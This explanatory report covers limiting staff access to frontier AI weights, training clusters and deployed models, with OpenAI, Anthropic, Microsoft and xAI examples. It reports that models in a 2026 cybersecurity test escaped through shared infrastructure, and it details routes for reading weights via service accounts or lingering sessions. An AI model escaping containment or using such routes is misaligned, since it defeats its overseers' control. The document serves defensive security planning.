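The company in the scenario is imaginary, and the levels rest largely on the judgment of 20 experts whom RAND consulted from May 2025. Nobody has measured how many leaks each level prevents. The case for level 2 is still fairly strong, because it costs little and clearly reduces what one stolen account can expose. The case for the top levels depends much more on how likely a state is to attack. A company can also choose different levels for different assets, and RAND gives the example of protecting weights at level 4 and ideas at level 2.

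### What the limits cost

The first cut in access usually disrupts the least work. When the invented company cut access to the weights from 1,000 people to 40, the number of compromised accounts with that access fell by an average of 4.8 a year. The company probably lost little, because most of the 960 people removed had never opened the weights. Going from 40 to 20 would reduce the number by only another 0.1 a year at the same rate, and would take access away from people who use it.

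Small delays can add up. If new rules make 1,000 people each spend ten minutes a day requesting access and waiting for it, they lose about 2% of an eight-hour day, which equals the work of roughly 21 people. A company can avoid much of this by approving routine requests quickly and not requiring requests for low-ranked components.

Dividing up ideas is more burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the burden to be small at levels 1 and 2 and noticeable at level 3. Level 4 bans AI coding assistants that don't run locally and restricts foreign travel. At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments can't belong to any other, which is a serious problem in a field where researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a particular company.

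Limiting access also means fewer people can notice problems with a project. A researcher on another team might recognise a flaw in a reward model because they made the same mistake last year, but only if they can look at the model. A manager could use the limits to hide an embarrassing test result from colleagues who would object. RAND's level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, but that doesn't help employees report problems they can't see.

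This is the best argument for giving safety researchers unusually broad access in the role table. Letting them request access only helps if they know which projects exist. At levels 2 and 3, a company could give its safety staff a full list of projects and owners while keeping the contents closed. That becomes much harder at level 5, where even the names of the people in a compartment are secret. A company at that level would need to put a safety researcher inside each compartment from the start, with a way to raise concerns outside it.

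## Limiting the training environment to the people on the run

Under the invented company's role table, researchers can run the weights but not open them. This is difficult to enforce on a training cluster, because a training job has to read the weights to change them, and the researcher who submits the job usually wrote its code. Keeping out people who don't work on the run is much easier, and ordinary software can do most of it.

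OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is one of the more detailed public descriptions of a training environment. It covers the supercomputers that OpenAI uses to train frontier models. OpenAI built them on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and manages them with Kubernetes, software that decides which machine runs which program. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), one very large cluster let research teams move faster and scale up without changing their code. But when many teams share machines and services, the company has to use software to separate the teams from one another.

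### Closing a cluster step by step

Suppose 30 people work on a training run called Atlas, and 370 other researchers use the same cluster. The company doesn't want those 370 to see the run's files, change its jobs or connect to its programs.

The company starts by giving Atlas its own partition, which Kubernetes calls a namespace. The namespace holds the run's jobs, settings and passwords, so the company can set permissions for them alone. This separation is fairly weak, since jobs from two namespaces can share a machine. A separate project in the cloud provider's own system is stronger, because it can have its own storage and administrators. A separate cluster is stronger still, but then other teams can't easily use Atlas's idle chips. OpenAI mentions "a series of research environments" for frontier models, but doesn't explain how it separates one run from another.

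Next, the company sets up roles. A Kubernetes role lists actions, such as viewing, creating or deleting, and the things they apply to, such as jobs, logs or passwords. An administrator gives the role to a person or group, either inside one namespace or across the whole cluster. Roles can only add permissions, not remove them, so if one of the 370 still has a cluster-wide role from an old on-call shift, they can reach Atlas no matter how carefully the company wrote the Atlas roles. Anyone checking such a cluster should therefore look first at the people and programs with cluster-wide roles.

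Roles control whether someone may submit a job. Admission rules check each submitted job and can reject it based on its configuration. Most importantly, they should reject "privileged" containers, which are packaged programs with nearly full control of the machine they run on, because these could read the memory of other jobs on that machine. The rules can also block software from outside the company's own store and jobs set to use a service account they aren't authorized for. OpenAI uses admission rules to control container privileges and network access. For some higher-risk tasks it adds gVisor, which puts an extra layer between the container and the machine's operating system.

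The network needs its own rules, because Kubernetes normally lets every program in a cluster connect to every other, even across namespaces. Atlas needs one rule that blocks incoming connections from other teams and another that blocks outgoing connections except to an allowlist of approved destinations. OpenAI blocks outgoing traffic by default and keeps its allowlist short by using private connections to cloud services where it can. Some vendors sell part of this ready-made. Red Hat's software, for example, automatically confines network traffic to each cluster that runs Ray, a tool for spreading one program over many machines.

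Jobs also need passwords and keys, such as the key to the checkpoint store. If a researcher pastes that key into a settings file, everyone who can read the file can read the checkpoints. OpenAI keeps such secrets in a key management service, where only authorised people and programs can retrieve or change them.

Finally, all of these rules are stored in files, and anyone who can edit those files can give themselves access. Companies usually change the files through a pipeline, a program that tests new code and then puts it into use. The pipeline needs very wide permissions, which makes it a good target for attackers. OpenAI limits who can create, open or start its infrastructure pipelines, and more than one person has to approve new code before it enters the version the pipeline installs. The pipeline also enforces the approved settings with every infrastructure change, usually several times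 a day, so a change that someone makes by hand shouldn't last long.

The namespace and the roles should keep a thief who takes over the account of one of the 370 out of Atlas, but a thief with the account of one of the 30 gets past both. The admission rules still make it hard for that thief to take over a whole machine, the network rules make it hard to send files to an outside server, and the thief can't loosen either without a second approver. But they can do anything the employee's job allows, which may include reading checkpoints. OpenAI requires several people to approve access to the storage that holds the weights, through a request system called AccessManager.

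OpenAI's account is a good template, but it is weak evidence of how tightly the company restricted access to its clusters. It introduces the list of protections for weights with the words "may include". OpenAI allows exceptions when other safeguards compensate, but doesn't say how many it has made. A security consultancy tested the research environment, but OpenAI didn't publish the findings. The account is more than two years old and describes a system on Azure, while OpenAI's job notice *Security Engineer* refers to infrastructure in several clouds. Each cloud has its own permission system, so the company has to set up and check the same restrictions in every one.

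### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The rules became much stricter in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped in July, partly through weaknesses in shared infrastructure.

Shared services weaken the isolation between runs. If every run downloads its software from the same internal server, that server has a connection into every namespace, and whoever takes it over may be able to reach them all. OpenAI removed shared services it considered potentially vulnerable and now requires stronger isolation for jobs that run untrusted code, including code written by a model. It also designed new network controls to prevent someone who takes over one job or supporting service from reaching the internet or another internal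 network without also compromising something else.

OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which is the change that matters most for limiting staff access. The company doesn't say whether the privileges belonged to people, programs or both, how many it removed, or how many remain.

The order in which OpenAI did the work is also interesting. After the July incident, it didn't remove unused permissions gradually, but stopped the risky work first:

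1. It stopped using frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.
2. It quickly restored one limited, more secure way to run code.
3. It went through the workloads one by one and decided whether each could safely resume. Some needed changes first.

Stopping all workloads closes security gaps sooner, and nobody has to guess which old permissions are dangerous, but it also interrupts a lot of legitimate work. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, OpenAI's upcoming model, were still paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

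OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The new system for monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses.

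OpenAI was mainly trying to contain models that can attack computer systems, so a company that only wants to keep its staff out of each other's runs shouldn't expect costs like these. OpenAI didn't publish a separate cost for reducing standing privileges or removing shared services.

OpenAI tightened the network again after another escape in September. Training restarted on 1 October without access to the live internet, and models now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Before the restart, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. It then used AI agents to attack the training environment, and they found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security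 risks*. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network restrictions.

An employee who controls a job could try the same routes as the agents. Every destination on the allowlist is a possible way out, even if it only receives error charts, so the security team needs to test each one.

It may also be hard to define who is "on the run". An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which the models train, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). If thousands of people count as being on the run, closing it to everyone else doesn't achieve much. The company would have to divide access within the run, for example by letting people who write practice tasks submit them without access to the cluster.

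Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that physically cutting AI data centres off from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom reports that he also doubted the security benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI's October change is much less disruptive, because a company can keep its models off the internet while researchers still log in through a controlled connection.

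### When submitting a job means reading the weights

Even inside Atlas, the 30 people don't all need the same access. Most of them have to submit jobs, and only a few have to open checkpoints. In practice the first permission often includes the second:

| Permission | Typical use | Does it give a way to read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| View charts and logs | Following the run | No, unless a job writes the weights to a log |
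| Start an approved job with new settings | Routine training | No, if the settings can't redirect the output |
| Submit a job with one's own code | Experiments | Yes, if the job runs under an account that can read the weights |
| Open a command line inside a running job | Debugging | Usually, because it can read the files the job can read |
| Read the checkpoint folder | Repairing or converting a checkpoint | Yes |
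| Administer the machines | Replacing faulty parts, fixing the network | Usually, through the machine's memory |

Companies are most likely to overlook the third row. In Kubernetes, someone who can create jobs in a namespace can normally run them under any service account there and use the passwords stored there. A researcher who can create jobs but has no permission to open the checkpoint folder could write a ten-line job that runs under the training program's service account and copies the latest checkpoint to their own folder. The researcher would then have the weights, because the system checks whether the service account may read the file, and it may.

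The company can block this by keeping the powerful service account in a separate namespace that only runs reviewed code. That works reasonably well for the main training run, but much less well for experiments. If 30 people each submit ten changed jobs a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing takes 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people. A reviewer could also easily miss the theft, since saving copies of the weights is a normal part of training.

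Most laboratories probably haven't separated the two permissions. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* guesses that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models (train existing models further) at frontier companies do so using scripts on machines that can reach the weights. If all 400 researchers in the example fine-tuned models, that would be 360 people. Each could save a copy of the weights and try to smuggle it out, perhaps in pieces. They could also run the model, or train a harmful version of it, without the company's usual logs.

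The 90% figure is an outsider's informed guess rather than a survey result, so the exact number is unreliable. But it would have to be badly wrong for only a few people to have a way to reach the weights.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now describes access to unreleased weights separately from access through an interface. The protections for the weights include multi-party approval and detailed logging. For interface access, the company promises to admit only authorised staff, review their access regularly, limit their rate of use and monitor them. It doesn't disclose how many researchers have each kind of access.

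### Training a model without touching its weights

If researchers can train a model through an interface, their code never has to run on a machine that holds the weights. The best-documented example is Tinker, a commercial service from the AI company Thinking Machines. The researcher writes a short program that runs on their own computer, and it sends instructions to servers that hold the model. According to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the main commands compute the changes, apply them, and make the trained model available for questions. A training session goes like this:

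1. The researcher's program sends a batch of examples and a formula that scores the model's output.
2. On the command `forward_backward`, the server runs the model on the examples and works out how to adjust its numbers to improve the score.
3. On the command `optim_step`, the server makes the adjustment.
4. The program repeats these steps, often thousands of times.
5. With `sample`, the researcher asks the changed model questions and reads the answers.

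Older training services let customers upload data but used the provider's own training method. With Tinker, researchers choose the data, the scoring and the order of the steps, so they can use it for most common ways of fine-tuning a model, including reinforcement learning.

Tinker doesn't change the original weights at all. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable numbers called an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA trains two narrow tables, B and A, and the model then uses

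W′ = W + BA

in place of W. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the two of them have 2 × 8,192 × 32 = 524,288 numbers, less than 0.8% as many. Many researchers can therefore share one copy of W on the server, each with their own adapter. Thinking Machines claims that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes, but it sells the service and has a reason to think so.

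Tinker isn't meant to keep weights secret. It works with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and customers can download the weights they have trained. A frontier company would have to build its own version and block or restrict downloads, which seems feasible. Baseten, which offers a similar service, has separate commands for saving and downloading a checkpoint, so a company could allow saving without allowing downloads. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* sends the same kind of commands to whatever server address the user enters, which suggests the design can work on a company's own machines.

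A stolen adapter would be a much smaller loss than stolen weights, because BA is almost useless to someone who doesn't have W. But the sizes of B and A would still reveal the dimensions of the model's internal tables, which the company may want to keep secret.

Someone who misuses a researcher's account can take far less through an interface like this, but they could still train a harmful version of the model and use it, or collect the model's answers to train an imitation. They would have to break into the server to get the original weights. Redwood Research expects the server to be far easier to defend than weights that researchers can load directly. All requests also pass through one service, where the company can log them. It is less clear whether the company could recognise a researcher who secretly trains bad behaviour into a model with data that looks harmless.

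Some research fits this arrangement better than the rest:

- Most work on reinforcement learning methods, new practice tasks and the effects of training on a model's personality can go through the interface.
- Pretraining research, new optimisers (the methods that adjust the weights) and work on making models run faster usually need deeper access. But researchers can often use small models or early checkpoints, which are less dangerous if somebody steals them.
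- Research on storing weights less precisely may need the finished model, because the result can depend on its exact numbers.
- Interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is the main field that needs direct access to the most capable models.

The last group includes many safety researchers, who already had the broadest access in the invented company's role table. A company that limited everyone to the interface would block some of the work that might show whether its models are safe. It would do better to make an exception for a named group and watch that group closely.

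Redwood Research thinks that most research at frontier companies, perhaps the vast majority, could be done without direct access to powerful models' weights, and that the change would be a big improvement even if 10% of researchers still needed it. In its example, that would cut the number of people with direct access from 360 to 40. The Redwood author had early access to the Tinker training interface and liked it, but acknowledged that it might waste computing power because each training step takes several trips over the network. Sharing one model among many users could make up for this. Nobody has published a comparison at a frontier company, so the overhead is unknown.

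### Controls for the people who still need the weights

For the remaining 40, the company needs controls that still work after someone has been authorised. Anthropic added several in May 2025, among more than 100 new security measures, and described them in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Two-party control, software allowlisting and limits on outgoing data are especially relevant here.

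With two-party control, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then ends automatically. A thief who has only stolen a password lacks the security key, and one who has also taken over a login session still needs the second person's authorisation.

Two-party control helps less against a malicious employee, who has the key and can probably get approval. After that, it doesn't stop them from copying the file.

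Software allowlisting lets a computer run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic uses it on employees' devices, together with software that detects attacks, and expects it to block less sophisticated malware. Allowlisting mainly protects honest employees from having their accounts taken over. It does much less to stop an employee who wants to steal something, because approved programs can also copy files. Linwei Ding copied Google's documents into a Notes app that most companies would allow.

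Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are more unusual, and it called them experimental. They restrict how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. Model weights are very large, so a low enough limit gives the company time to notice a theft. For a model of 1 TB, the transfer times would be:

| Speed limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
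| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At the highest speed, the theft could be over before anyone had read the alert, while at the lowest the security team would have about three months. If a tenth of the data is enough, as RAND advises companies to assume, those three months shrink to nine days. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic doesn't publish its limits.

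Limiting outbound data is the most useful of the three controls against an authorised employee who turns malicious, because the limit applies regardless of who requested or approved the transfer. It helps only if the limit is low and covers every way out of the environment. In its announcement, Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and said it hoped to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult.

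Anthropic tightened its controls on code changes, much as OpenAI had done with its pipelines. In the repositories that matter most for security, some changes now need extra reviews, every change needs a digital signature, and named teams own the critical parts. This makes it harder for someone to use one engineer's account to switch off the other controls. Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes. This saves time, but the reviews then depend partly on how well Claude spots a harmful change disguised as a routine one.

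These controls probably make theft harder for the people with the best access, but Anthropic didn't claim that they were enough to stop it. That same month, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. It also listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some people or systems could evidently still get around them.

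Less is known about what has changed since. Anthropic's security goals are now in a public roadmap that includes ambitious research on information security, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. In autumn 2026 Anthropic began restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. That could close some routes by which weights might leave, but it doesn't show how fast data can leave by the remaining routes or how many employees can still request the weights.

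## Granting access for a limited time

After the invented company cuts access, 40 people can still open the weights file, but hardly any of them need it every day. Time-limited access suits them better than standing access. Anthropic's two-party control provides time-limited access, but OpenAI has said more about the system it uses to grant it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer on the Atlas run has to repair a damaged checkpoint:

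1. She looks up the checkpoint folder in the request system and picks a role. A narrow role opens only that folder, while a broader one opens all the run's storage.
2. She gives a reason that somebody else can check, such as the number of the fault report.
3. A policy names the people who may approve the request. The folder's owner wrote it in advance, so she can't pick a friend or approve it herself.
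4. The approvers agree, and she gets access for four hours.
5. The system logs what she opens, copies and changes, alongside her reason.
6. After four hours the permission ends. If she hasn't finished, she has to make a new request and explain why she needs more time.

The reason given in an access request is still useful after the request is approved, because a reviewer can compare it with the log. If someone asked to repair one checkpoint and then copied 60, the reviewer can see that something is wrong. With standing access, the reviewer would see from the same log only that an authorised person had read files she was allowed to read.

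### What OpenAI has said about AccessManager

AccessManager, the system through which several people approve access to OpenAI's stored weights, follows much the same steps. OpenAI says the system's policies determine who approves each request and can be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless the holder renews them.

OpenAI didn't publish how long an access grant lasts, how many approvers it needs or what a renewal requires. Its description would fit a four-hour grant or a 90-day one.

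OpenAI built GPT-4 into AccessManager to help people choose a role, which is the tool's most unusual feature. Someone who needs one folder may not know which role opens it, and the easy choice is a broad role that is sure to work. With GPT-4, the user searches for the resource and the model suggests roles that would open it, ideally more specific than those the user would have found alone. The user checks the suggestion when making the request, and approvers check it again if the role's policy requires several approvals.

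The model can only suggest roles that already exist, though. If the narrowest role that grants access to the Atlas checkpoints also grants access to every other run's checkpoints, somebody has to create a narrower one first.

That description dates from June 2024. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, an undated job notice online in June 2026, asks the new manager to "replace broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access". Routine access would become automatic, while sensitive access would be time-limited and depend on the circumstances. The manager would also build a catalogue of resources that takes account of each one's owner, sensitivity and use, so that the system can explain its decisions. The plan covers AI agents as well as staff.

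The notice describes work OpenAI wanted someone to do and doesn't show that the work was finished. It is fairly good evidence that OpenAI still had broad standing access two years after describing AccessManager, since otherwise there would be nothing to replace. OpenAI didn't say whether its August 2026 cut in standing privileges was part of the same plan.

A thief with a stolen account gets automatic access as quickly as the employee would, so a company should reserve it for low-ranked components such as training charts.

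### How Microsoft's Lockbox compares

Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* describes a stricter default, under which the engineers who run its online services have no standing access to customers' content and no standing administrator rights on live systems. When they need either, they request it through a tool called Lockbox.

| | OpenAI's AccessManager | Microsoft's Lockbox |
|---|---|---|
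| What it covers | Research infrastructure, including storage for weights | Online services, not model training |
| Conditions for making a request | Not published | Screening, training and a manager's approval, with retraining every year and rescreening every two years |
| Requests for too much | GPT-4 suggests more specific roles | Lockbox rejects anything outside the engineer's eligibility |
| Approval | People named by a policy, and more than one for weight storage | An authorised reviewer, plus the customer if it has turned on Customer Lockbox |
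| End of access | Automatic, unless the holder renews | Automatic |
| Outside checks | A security test with unpublished findings | Regular audits, some of which list time-limited access as a control |

Lockbox separates permission to request access from access itself. In the invented company, the 40 people on the list would be allowed to request access to the weights file, but on a typical evening none of them could open it. A thief who took over the account of an employee who isn't on the list couldn't send a request to an approver.

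If a customer with Microsoft's Customer Lockbox doesn't respond to an engineer's access request in time, the request expires and the engineer gets no access. A company should also let requests expire when its own approvers don't respond. If silence counted as approval, a thief could get access by sending requests at night, when nobody is likely to answer.

Lockbox shows that a large company can run live services with time-limited access, but Microsoft's engineers mostly step in when something needs fixing. Researchers on a training run may need access several times a day, so they would find the same rules more disruptive.

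### How much a time limit reduces the risk

If 40 people have standing access, they hold 40 × 730 = 29,200 person-hours of access in a 730-hour month, mostly while they are asleep or working on something else. If each person needs only two four-hour grants a month, the total is 40 × 2 × 4 = 320 person-hours, or about 1% as much.

The risk doesn't fall by 99%, because a thief can wait. Suppose the grants fall at random times:

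| What the thief controls | Chance of having an open grant to use |
|---|---|
| One account, for a moment | 1% |
| One account, for a week | About 41% |
| One account, for a month | 100% |
| All 40 accounts, for a day | About 93% |

A time limit works well against a thief who gets in briefly, but much less well against one who can stay hidden. Short access grants are more effective if the company also makes stolen logins expire quickly and checks laptops for malware.

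The thief could also request a grant, perhaps by copying the reason from an old request. This is riskier than waiting, because an approver may ask the employee about it. The employee should get a message on a separate device whenever someone makes a request in their name.

A malicious employee doesn't need to wait for anyone else's grant, because they get two of their own each month. At 100 megabits per second, they could send out 180 GB during a four-hour grant, and a thief may need only 100 GB, a tenth of a 1 TB model.

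Time limits are far more effective against this person when combined with a low limit on outgoing data. At 1 megabit per second, sending out that tenth takes nine days, but it takes almost 28 months if the employee can only send data during their eight hours of granted access a month.

This calculation fails if the employee uses the grant to copy the file to a scratch folder inside the training environment, which might take minutes, and then sends it out slowly after the grant has ended. The company also has to block copying to other folders, because otherwise the time limit does not shorten the nine days.

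### Choosing how long a grant lasts

A grant should last about as long as the task, and logs of past tasks are the best way to estimate that. If nine out of ten checkpoint repairs take less than three hours, four hours is a reasonable default, and engineers who need longer can renew. The default should not be based on the longest repair on record, because if one repair took a week, every engineer would get a week of access.

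Pretraining can take months, but only the training program's service account needs access to the checkpoints throughout. Staff can have longer access to less sensitive things. For example, they could view the charts for the whole run, with the run's lead confirming the list of names every month, and request checkpoints for a few hours at a time. The service account's permission should end when the run does. Staff should get a warning well before the end date, because a permission that expires in the middle of the night could stop the whole run.

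On-call engineers can't always wait for approval. If a storage system fails at 3 a.m., finding two approvers could take longer than the repair. The company can approve the engineer before the shift and let access begin only when an alert comes in. The approval should end with the shift. During a week-long shift with three two-hour incidents, the engineer would have access for six of the 168 hours.

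**Emergency access** is for cases when the normal process doesn't work. For example, the request system might be down, so the people who have to repair it can't use it to request access. Engineers call this "break-glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm. There is very little public information about how AI companies handle it. OpenAI's job notice says only that break-glass should be "exceptional", and sets no limit on how often staff can use it or what they can reach with it.

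A company could store the emergency login outside the request system and require two people to retrieve it. Each use should immediately alert the security team, which should replace the login afterwards and review what people did with it. Emergency access to the cluster doesn't have to include the weights, since restarting a failed service rarely requires opening a checkpoint. If staff use emergency access every week, the normal process is probably too slow, and the company should fix that before blaming them.

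**People who change teams or leave** should lose both their current grants and their eligibility to request new ones. If the company ends only the grants, an engineer who has moved to another team can still make a convincing request for access.

### When a time limit exists only on paper

A company can have an expiry date on every grant and still have something close to standing access.

Automatic renewal is the easiest way for temporary access to become permanent in practice. Someone gets tired of asking for the same folder, so an administrator adds a setting that extends the grant whenever it runs out. Each grant still looks short in the list, so the security team should join consecutive grants and look for people who have had access for weeks without a break, especially if they rarely opened the files. The team can also check the total person-hours of access each month. If 40 people hold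 20,000 hours instead of 320, the time limit isn't restricting access much.

Approvers may also stop reading the requests. Forty people with two grants each make 80 requests a month, which means 160 decisions if each request needs two approvers. Most requests will be legitimate, so approvers get into the habit of approving them quickly. The clearest sign is a very short time between opening a request and approving it. Someone who takes four seconds hasn't compared the reason with a fault report. A lack of refusals is weaker evidence, since staff seldom ask for things they obviously can't have. The security team can test whether approvers are reading by occasionally sending a request with a reason that makes no sense, such as a repair to a checkpoint that doesn't exist.

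Sessions that outlast the grant are harder to see. Many systems check permission only when someone connects. If an engineer opens a command line five minutes before her grant ends, she may still be able to read the folder the next morning. A job she submitted during the grant could keep copying files for days. To find these cases, the security team can compare the time each grant ended with the last time the person, or any job they started, read the files. It can also open a session, let the grant expire and try to read a file.

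OpenAI doesn't say whether AccessManager closes sessions that are already open when a grant expires, so anyone judging such a system should ask.

### A departing engineer at xAI

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. The court documents give unusually exact dates, which makes the case a good test of how much time limits can do about someone who is about to leave. Most of what follows comes from one side. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the main events were:

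| Date | What xAI alleges |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2024 | Li joins as one of about 20 engineers |
| 25 July 2025 | He copies confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controls |
| 28 July | He resigns, having already accepted a job at OpenAI |
| 1 August | On his last day, he signs a statement that he has returned everything |
| 11 August | xAI finds the copying in a routine review of security logs |

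xAI also alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and that he admitted this in two meetings and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. It says that he later claimed not to remember the password to the most important account, which he had changed on the day xAI confronted him.

On 2 September 2025, before any court had decided whether these allegations were true, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Li had to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days, and couldn't work on generative AI for a competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order, which requires much less proof than a verdict. Li's lawyer had also conceded that Lin would issue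 one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), so the order is weak evidence about what happened.

*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, reports that OpenAI revoked its offer to Li and he never started there. Citing Li's own filings, the firm also reports that the FBI searched his home the day before xAI sued and that he was the subject of a criminal investigation.

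xAI separately sued OpenAI and lost. In February 2026 Judge Lin wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees" but had no plausible claim against OpenAI, as Heise's *No plausible claim* reported. She dismissed the case again on 15 June because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Neither ruling decides the case against Li.

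If xAI's dates are right, Li resigned three days after the copying and his last day was seven days after it, so the usual practice of removing access at either point would have been too late. Expiring grants have an advantage here because they end whether or not the company knows that someone is leaving.

Limiting access by role would probably have helped very little in Li's case. xAI says that it gave him "restricted and controlled access", but also that he was responsible for components across its whole technology stack, and both can be true when a job is that broad. Even someone with such a job doesn't work on everything at once. Suppose an engineer is responsible for eight components but has open grants for only two. If they decide to copy all eight, they have to request access to the other six. Six unusual requests in a day should set off an alert, provided that someone counts requests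 across all the components instead of leaving each owner to judge one alone.

An engineer who plans further ahead can avoid this by copying the components over several months, each during an ordinary grant. The complaint does not show how long Li had planned the alleged copying.

A bigger problem is that an expired grant doesn't delete files the employee has already downloaded, and xAI alleges that Li copied the files from his work laptop. Time limits on source code are therefore much more useful if engineers work on a remote machine and can't save files to their own. Microsoft's engineers use special workstations for live systems, with locked USB ports and only the software they need, which blocks some of the same ways of copying files.

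xAI's own security software might have made the most difference. By xAI's account, its purpose was to detect and prevent this kind of copying, and it recorded enough for a reviewer to find it 17 days later. If someone had reviewed those logs on the day of the copying, xAI could have confronted Li a week before his last day, while he still worked there and before he signed the statement.

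## Giving read-only access to deployed models

Once a model has users, the risks include bad changes to the live service as well as stolen files. A bad change can reach every user within minutes. Many employees have good reasons to look at a released model, and read-only access lets them do so without being able to change it.

### What staff need to see after release

Developers and training staff mostly want routine information about a deployed model, such as which version is running and what is in its system prompt (the written instructions the company puts before each conversation). They track how many requests fail, how many the model refuses, and how often the safety classifiers raise an alert. Occasionally someone has to read a user's conversation to understand a complaint.

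Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) illustrates why many people should see this information. On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which made some answers worse. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread requests across servers, and two days later the bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with what looked like a routine change. If a chart of complaints had also marked the time of every change, somebody on another team might have made the connection.

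The person who spots a problem like this rarely has to fix it themselves. At the invented company, perhaps 500 of the 1,000 employees have reason to look at these charts, but a dozen serving engineers are enough to maintain the settings. If all 500 could edit the settings, a well-meant mistake by any of them could affect every user.

### Separating viewing from changing

A company can separate the two in four steps:

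1. The live service sends copies of its measurements and logs to a separate store, and the dashboards read from that store. Someone with only a dashboard login has no connection to the live service.
2. Most staff get a viewer role, which opens the dashboards but can't edit any settings.
3. Before the logs reach the store, a program removes names, email addresses, passwords and the text of conversations. It keeps the request number, the time, the model version and whether the model refused.
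4. Every change to the live service goes through a reviewed pipeline, like changes to the training cluster's rules. The pipeline first tries the change on a small share of users, and it keeps the previous version so that an engineer can restore it quickly, which is called a rollback.

Only the pipeline's service account should be able to write to the live settings. If engineers also keep that permission for convenience, they can skip the review when they are in a hurry.

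Microsoft makes a similar split for customers of Foundry, its service for running AI models. Most users can view compliance information but can't create the policies that set minimum safety controls, such as content filters. Dashboards can also show what people use a model for without showing their conversations. Clio, a tool that Anthropic built for this, reports only general patterns, leaves out groups too small to protect individuals, and gives employees no access to the raw text.

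Reviews can miss problems even when everyone follows the rules. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, telling the model to keep its answers short. It had tested the line for several weeks without finding a problem, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it. Several human and automated reviews also missed a separate bug in the same product, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

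Tighter permissions wouldn't have prevented either problem, because the people making the changes were doing their jobs. Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to that prompt, along with gradual releases for changes that could make the model less capable. If a change reaches only 5% of users at first, a fault that takes four days to find affects a twentieth as many people. But the fault may take longer to find, since fewer people will complain.

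### The changes to Grok's system prompt

xAI had to explain three bad changes to its chatbot Grok in 2025, and it blamed employees for the first two.

In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it because they thought it would help. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. eWeek reported that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change, so xAI apparently had some kind of review, which failed.

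At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball salaries or wrestling. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI wrote that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", and promised three controls:

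- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
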